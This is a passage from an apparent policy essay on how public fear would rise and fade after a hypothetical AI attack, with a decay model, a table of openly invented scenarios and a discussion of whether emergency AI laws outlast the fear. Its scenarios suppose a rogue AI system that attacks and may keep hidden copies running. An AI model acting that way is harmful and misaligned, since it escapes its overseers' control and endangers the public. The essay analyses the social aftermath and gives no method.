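Here F(t) is the percentage afraid after t months, P is the peak (80), B is the level that fear falls towards (30), and h is the half-life in months (2). After two months, 30 + 50 × 1/2 = 55 percent are still afraid. The drop in American air travel shrank from 20 percent in October 2001 to 12 percent in December, which implies a half-life of about 2.7 months, though travel is only a rough guide to fear.

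The table compares this case with three others. In the first, a second attack after six months raises fear back to 80 percent, after which fear falls towards 40 percent instead of 30. In the other two, people believe copies of the system may still be running, so fear falls only towards 60 percent. In one of them, investigators rule out any copies after six months, and fear then starts falling towards 30 percent.

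| Months after the first attack | One attack | Second attack at six months | Copies ruled out at six months | Copies never ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 43% | 43% | 65% | 65% |
| 6 | 36% | 80% | 63% | 63% |
| 8 | 33% | 60% | 46% | 61% |
| 10 | 32% | 50% | 38% | 61% |
| 12 | 31% | 45% | 34% | 60% |
| **Total months with more than half afraid** | **2.6** | **6.6** | **7.4** | **No limit** |

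In this example, six months of doubt about whether copies exist keeps a majority afraid longer than a second attack does. But this result depends on the invented numbers. If the possibility of copies kept 45 percent of people afraid instead of 60 percent, a majority would be afraid for only 5.6 months.

Researchers would need to measure more than the peak of fear to tell these cases apart. Richard John, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, proposed four measurements, according to notes from a 2009 workshop (Shostack + Friends, 2009): how far perceived risk rises, how long it stays high, how long it takes to return to its baseline, and whether the baseline itself changes. In the example, fear rises by 60 points after one attack and later settles 10 points above its original baseline. Measuring either change requires a survey from before the attack.

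A second attack might also frighten people less than the first. During a wave of attacks in Israel between 2000 and 2003, hotel stays by foreign tourists fell sharply, while stays by Israelis hardly changed. Yechiam, Barron and Erev, who reported this, suggested that Israelis became less afraid because most of their trips to public places ended safely. Ayton and colleagues point out another explanation, that foreigners could easily holiday elsewhere, while Israelis were already living with the danger.

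If Yechiam and colleagues are right, people who kept using AI after an attack might calm down sooner than those who avoided it. But safe conversations with a chatbot are weak evidence about whether a hidden copy of another system is planning something. A second attack could also show that the first wasn't a freak accident, and fear might then rise higher than before.

### Laws that outlast the fear

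Laws don't fade as fear does. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described what he called the issue-attention cycle, which Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, set out in five stages:

1. The problem exists, but the public pays little attention.
2. People discover it with alarm and feel enthusiastic about solving it.
3. They realise how much real progress would cost.
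4. Public interest gradually declines.
5. Interest settles at a low level, though usually higher than before the alarm.

An AI attack could take the public from the first stage to the second in a day. Peters and Hogwood criticised Downs for leaving unclear whether governments act before or after people realise the costs. The order matters because a government that acts early may create an agency that outlasts the enthusiasm.

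Downs had relied on his impressions, so Peters and Hogwood tested the idea on 2,071 changes to American federal agencies between 1933 and 1982, counting new agencies, replacements and closures. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade, usually during or just after the period of greatest public concern. For areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it, even though public attention had fallen.

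The test is limited because an agency can be reorganised without changing what it does, and a policy can change while the agency stays the same. Some of the increase may also reflect the general growth of government rather than a lasting effect of the original alarm.

There are good reasons to expect laws to last, however. A new agency's staff and the people who benefit from its work may resist its closure. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may want their competitors to face it too. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2000) describes American policy as mostly stable, with occasional bursts of dramatic change. A law passed during one of these bursts could last through the stable period that follows.

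The response to the 2001 anthrax letters is an example. The attacks killed five people and turned out to have no connection to international terrorism. Burns and Slovic nevertheless link the attacks, which came so soon after September 11, to massive programmes of research, disaster planning and vaccine stockpiling. They note that calls for such preparation continued after the fear had declined.

Lasting security measures can be poor value for money. Ayton and colleagues cite an estimate that the extra American spending on homeland security after September 11 came to between $64 million and $600 million for each life saved, when regulators normally aim for $1 million to $10 million. Legislators could guard against this by giving emergency AI laws an expiry date, so that someone has to justify renewing them once people are calmer.

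An expiry date on an AI safety law would carry its own risk, because fear can fade while the danger remains. People on the Gulf Coast became less worried about hurricanes after two quiet years, though the coast was no safer. If the law came up for renewal after a similar lull, legislators might let it lapse simply because few voters were still thinking about the attack.
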